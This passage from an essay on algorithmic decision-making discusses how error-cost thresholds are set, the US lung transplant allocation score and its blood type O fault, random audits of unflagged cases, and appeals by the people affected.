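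*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013) had patients and professionals choose between colon cancer scans that differed in how many cancers they found and how many healthy people they wrongly flagged. The median patient would accept 4,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, while the median professional would accept 1,250. By the threshold formula, the patients' ratio implies further tests once the risk of cancer reaches about 0.02 percent, and the professionals' ratio implies them at about 0.08 percent. The patients' figure is imprecise because at least a quarter of them would have accepted more false alarms than the largest number offered. The gap is still large enough to matter to a screening program with only professionals on its panel.

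A survey can fail to produce a cost ratio if it lets people ask for fewer errors of both kinds. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) surveyed random samples of Swedish doctors and other adults about software that decides which patients with chest pain need urgent referral. They told participants that a nurse would correctly refer 84 of 100 true emergencies and needlessly refer 66 of 100 other patients. Doctors wanted the software to catch 95 of the emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups also wanted needless referrals cut to 50. Since they asked for software that beats the nurse on both measures, their answers do not show how many needless referrals they would accept to catch one more emergency.

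Developers largely set such targets themselves, as *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out, but sometimes the agency that buys the system sets them. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, Philadelphia's probation department wanted to predict which people under its supervision would commit a homicide. The department was willing to accept more false positives than false negatives, and Berk and colleagues built weights for both kinds of error into the model.

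The model correctly classified 43 percent of the people who committed a homicide and 93 percent of those who did not. A traditional method identified less than 1 percent of the first group and 99 percent of the second. The digest presents this as an advantage of machine learning, but the difference may partly reflect how heavily the model weighted missed offenders against false alarms, because lowering the traditional method's threshold would also have caught more offenders. The agency chose that weighting, although it also affected the people under its supervision, including the 7 percent of non-offenders whom the model wrongly flagged.

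### Publishing reasons

HRSA publishes the weights in the lung score, so people can see when they change. In November 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on efficient placement from 10 to 15 percent and reduce the other weights in proportion. The weights on urgency and survival after transplant each fell from 25 to about 23.6 percent. The published reasons were to shorten journeys, simplify logistics and reduce the number of lungs given to people out of order.

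The change took effect in May 2026 as an emergency measure. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group campaigning against the change, says in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board acted without first asking for public comments and against the unanimous opposition of its lung committee. Directors of lung programs in California and Washington also objected, arguing that the new weights would reduce access for their patients. RT Magazine, a trade publication, reported that, according to modeling, the change might displace nearly 24 percent of the highest-priority candidates. The board invited comments until July 3 and planned to vote again on whether to make the change permanent.

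Publication let critics argue about a specific five percentage points instead of complaining vaguely about bias, but it did not give them a vote. The board went beyond the 9 or 10 percent that the committee and the public had favored in 2020. An agency that publishes its reasons still needs a rule about who must agree before it changes a weight.

Some philosophers of science also doubt that developers can fully disclose the values in a machine learning system. Developers can usually explain a label because they chose it deliberately. For example, an employer can say why it used sales figures to identify good employees. But an account of what developers intended will not include effects they did not foresee. A model can also learn a rule that nobody intended, as when one skin cancer classifier learned that malignant growths were more likely to have been photographed beside a ruler.

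Describing a system's likely effects would be more useful to the people it affects than describing its designers' motives. But someone has to discover those effects first, which becomes harder as models find more surprising patterns. Readers and developers may also mean different things by a word such as "fair". The proposed value labels for medical tools partly avoid these problems by testing what a tool recommends, though only in conflicts that someone thought to test. Developers should publish their reasons, but nobody should treat a sincere explanation as proof that the system has the intended effects.

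### Checking the cases nobody flagged

A hospital could have the clinician read a random tenth of the unflagged charts. On the invented ward, that means 88 of the 880 patients, of whom about five will deteriorate. Even if she spots all five, the other 45 who deteriorate will go without a visit. Random review therefore corrects few misses, but it can help estimate how many there are. One round gives only a rough estimate, because the sample could easily contain two patients who deteriorate, or eight.

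A ward needs this estimate less than most users do, since staff eventually find out which patients deteriorated. Random review is more valuable when misses can stay hidden, as with child neglect or benefit fraud. If a welfare agency investigates only flagged claims, it will record almost no fraud among the rest, and a model trained on those records will rate such claims as safe.

In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with low scores, which is a stronger safeguard. The trial's good results do not show whether reading only a sample of the low-scoring ones would have been safe. A program that wants to save more radiologist time would have to test that separately.

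### Auditing outcomes

An audit of outcomes found a serious fault in the lung score within months. Patients with blood type O can accept lungs from fewer donors than other patients, and one aim of the score was to improve their chances. Simulations had predicted that it would, but OPTN (2024) reports that the share of transplants going to type O patients fell in the first three months.

The network found the cause in July 2023. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* explains that the simulation had left out screening for incompatible blood types, so it overestimated how many lungs type O patients would get. That September, about six months after introducing the score, the network changed how it awards points for blood type. The transplant rate for type O patients then rose from 218 to 263 per 100 patient-years, close to the rate before the new score.

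A surgeon deciding whether to accept a lung for one patient could not have found this fault, because each ranking followed the rules and the allocation software screened blood types correctly. Publishing the designers' reasons would not have exposed it either, because the designers sincerely meant to help type O patients. To find it, someone had to think of comparing results by blood type and then make the comparison.

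The omission in the simulation was a factual error, but deciding how far to correct its effects requires a value judgment. According to OPTN (2025), the lung committee was still looking for ways to bring transplant rates and waiting times for type O patients closer to those of other patients. The audit can measure the remaining gap, but people have to decide how much of it to accept, because giving more points for blood type leaves fewer for other factors, such as urgency.

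### Appeals and the person judged

Most appeals change the result for one person. For example, a lung transplant program can ask a review board for an exception that gives a patient extra points, but everyone else's score stays the same.

A legal challenge can go further and change the rules for other people too. Until 2017, US rules gave priority to lung candidates in the donor's local service area, and these areas differed greatly in size, population and number of donors. After a lawsuit in New York, the network replaced them for all candidates with circles around the donor hospital, starting at a radius of 250 nautical miles. Shin and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time that lungs spent without a blood supply then rose from 5.33 to 5.53 hours, a small drawback for some candidates. The SCHUFA case similarly began with one woman's request for her data and led to a ruling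 that applies to other credit scores.

People can bring these challenges only if they know they have a complaint. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually centers on the professional who operates the system and neglects the person affected by the decision. A judge or doctor may exercise sound judgment with the software's help, but Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decision.

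Ji also thinks that work on appeals tends to start too late, after an institution has fixed the target. A rejected loan applicant might learn that earning $3,000 more would have changed the result, but not whether the lender should have used that target. Ji is writing mainly about choices that shape a life, such as a career, and a patient having a medical emergency cannot change a hospital's software. Patients could do so beforehand, though, by joining the panel that sets the threshold.

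The type O patients show why the operator's standpoint is not enough. A type O patient waiting for a lung in summer 2023 might have had a surgeon who judged every offer correctly. The patient would have had no refusal to appeal, because each lung he did not get went to someone with a higher score. To learn that the score put him at a disadvantage, he would have needed figures for every type O patient in the country. Ji wants institutions to acknowledge and repair the loss of opportunity that such failures cause. The September correction helped type O patients who were still waiting, but it could not help any who had already died.
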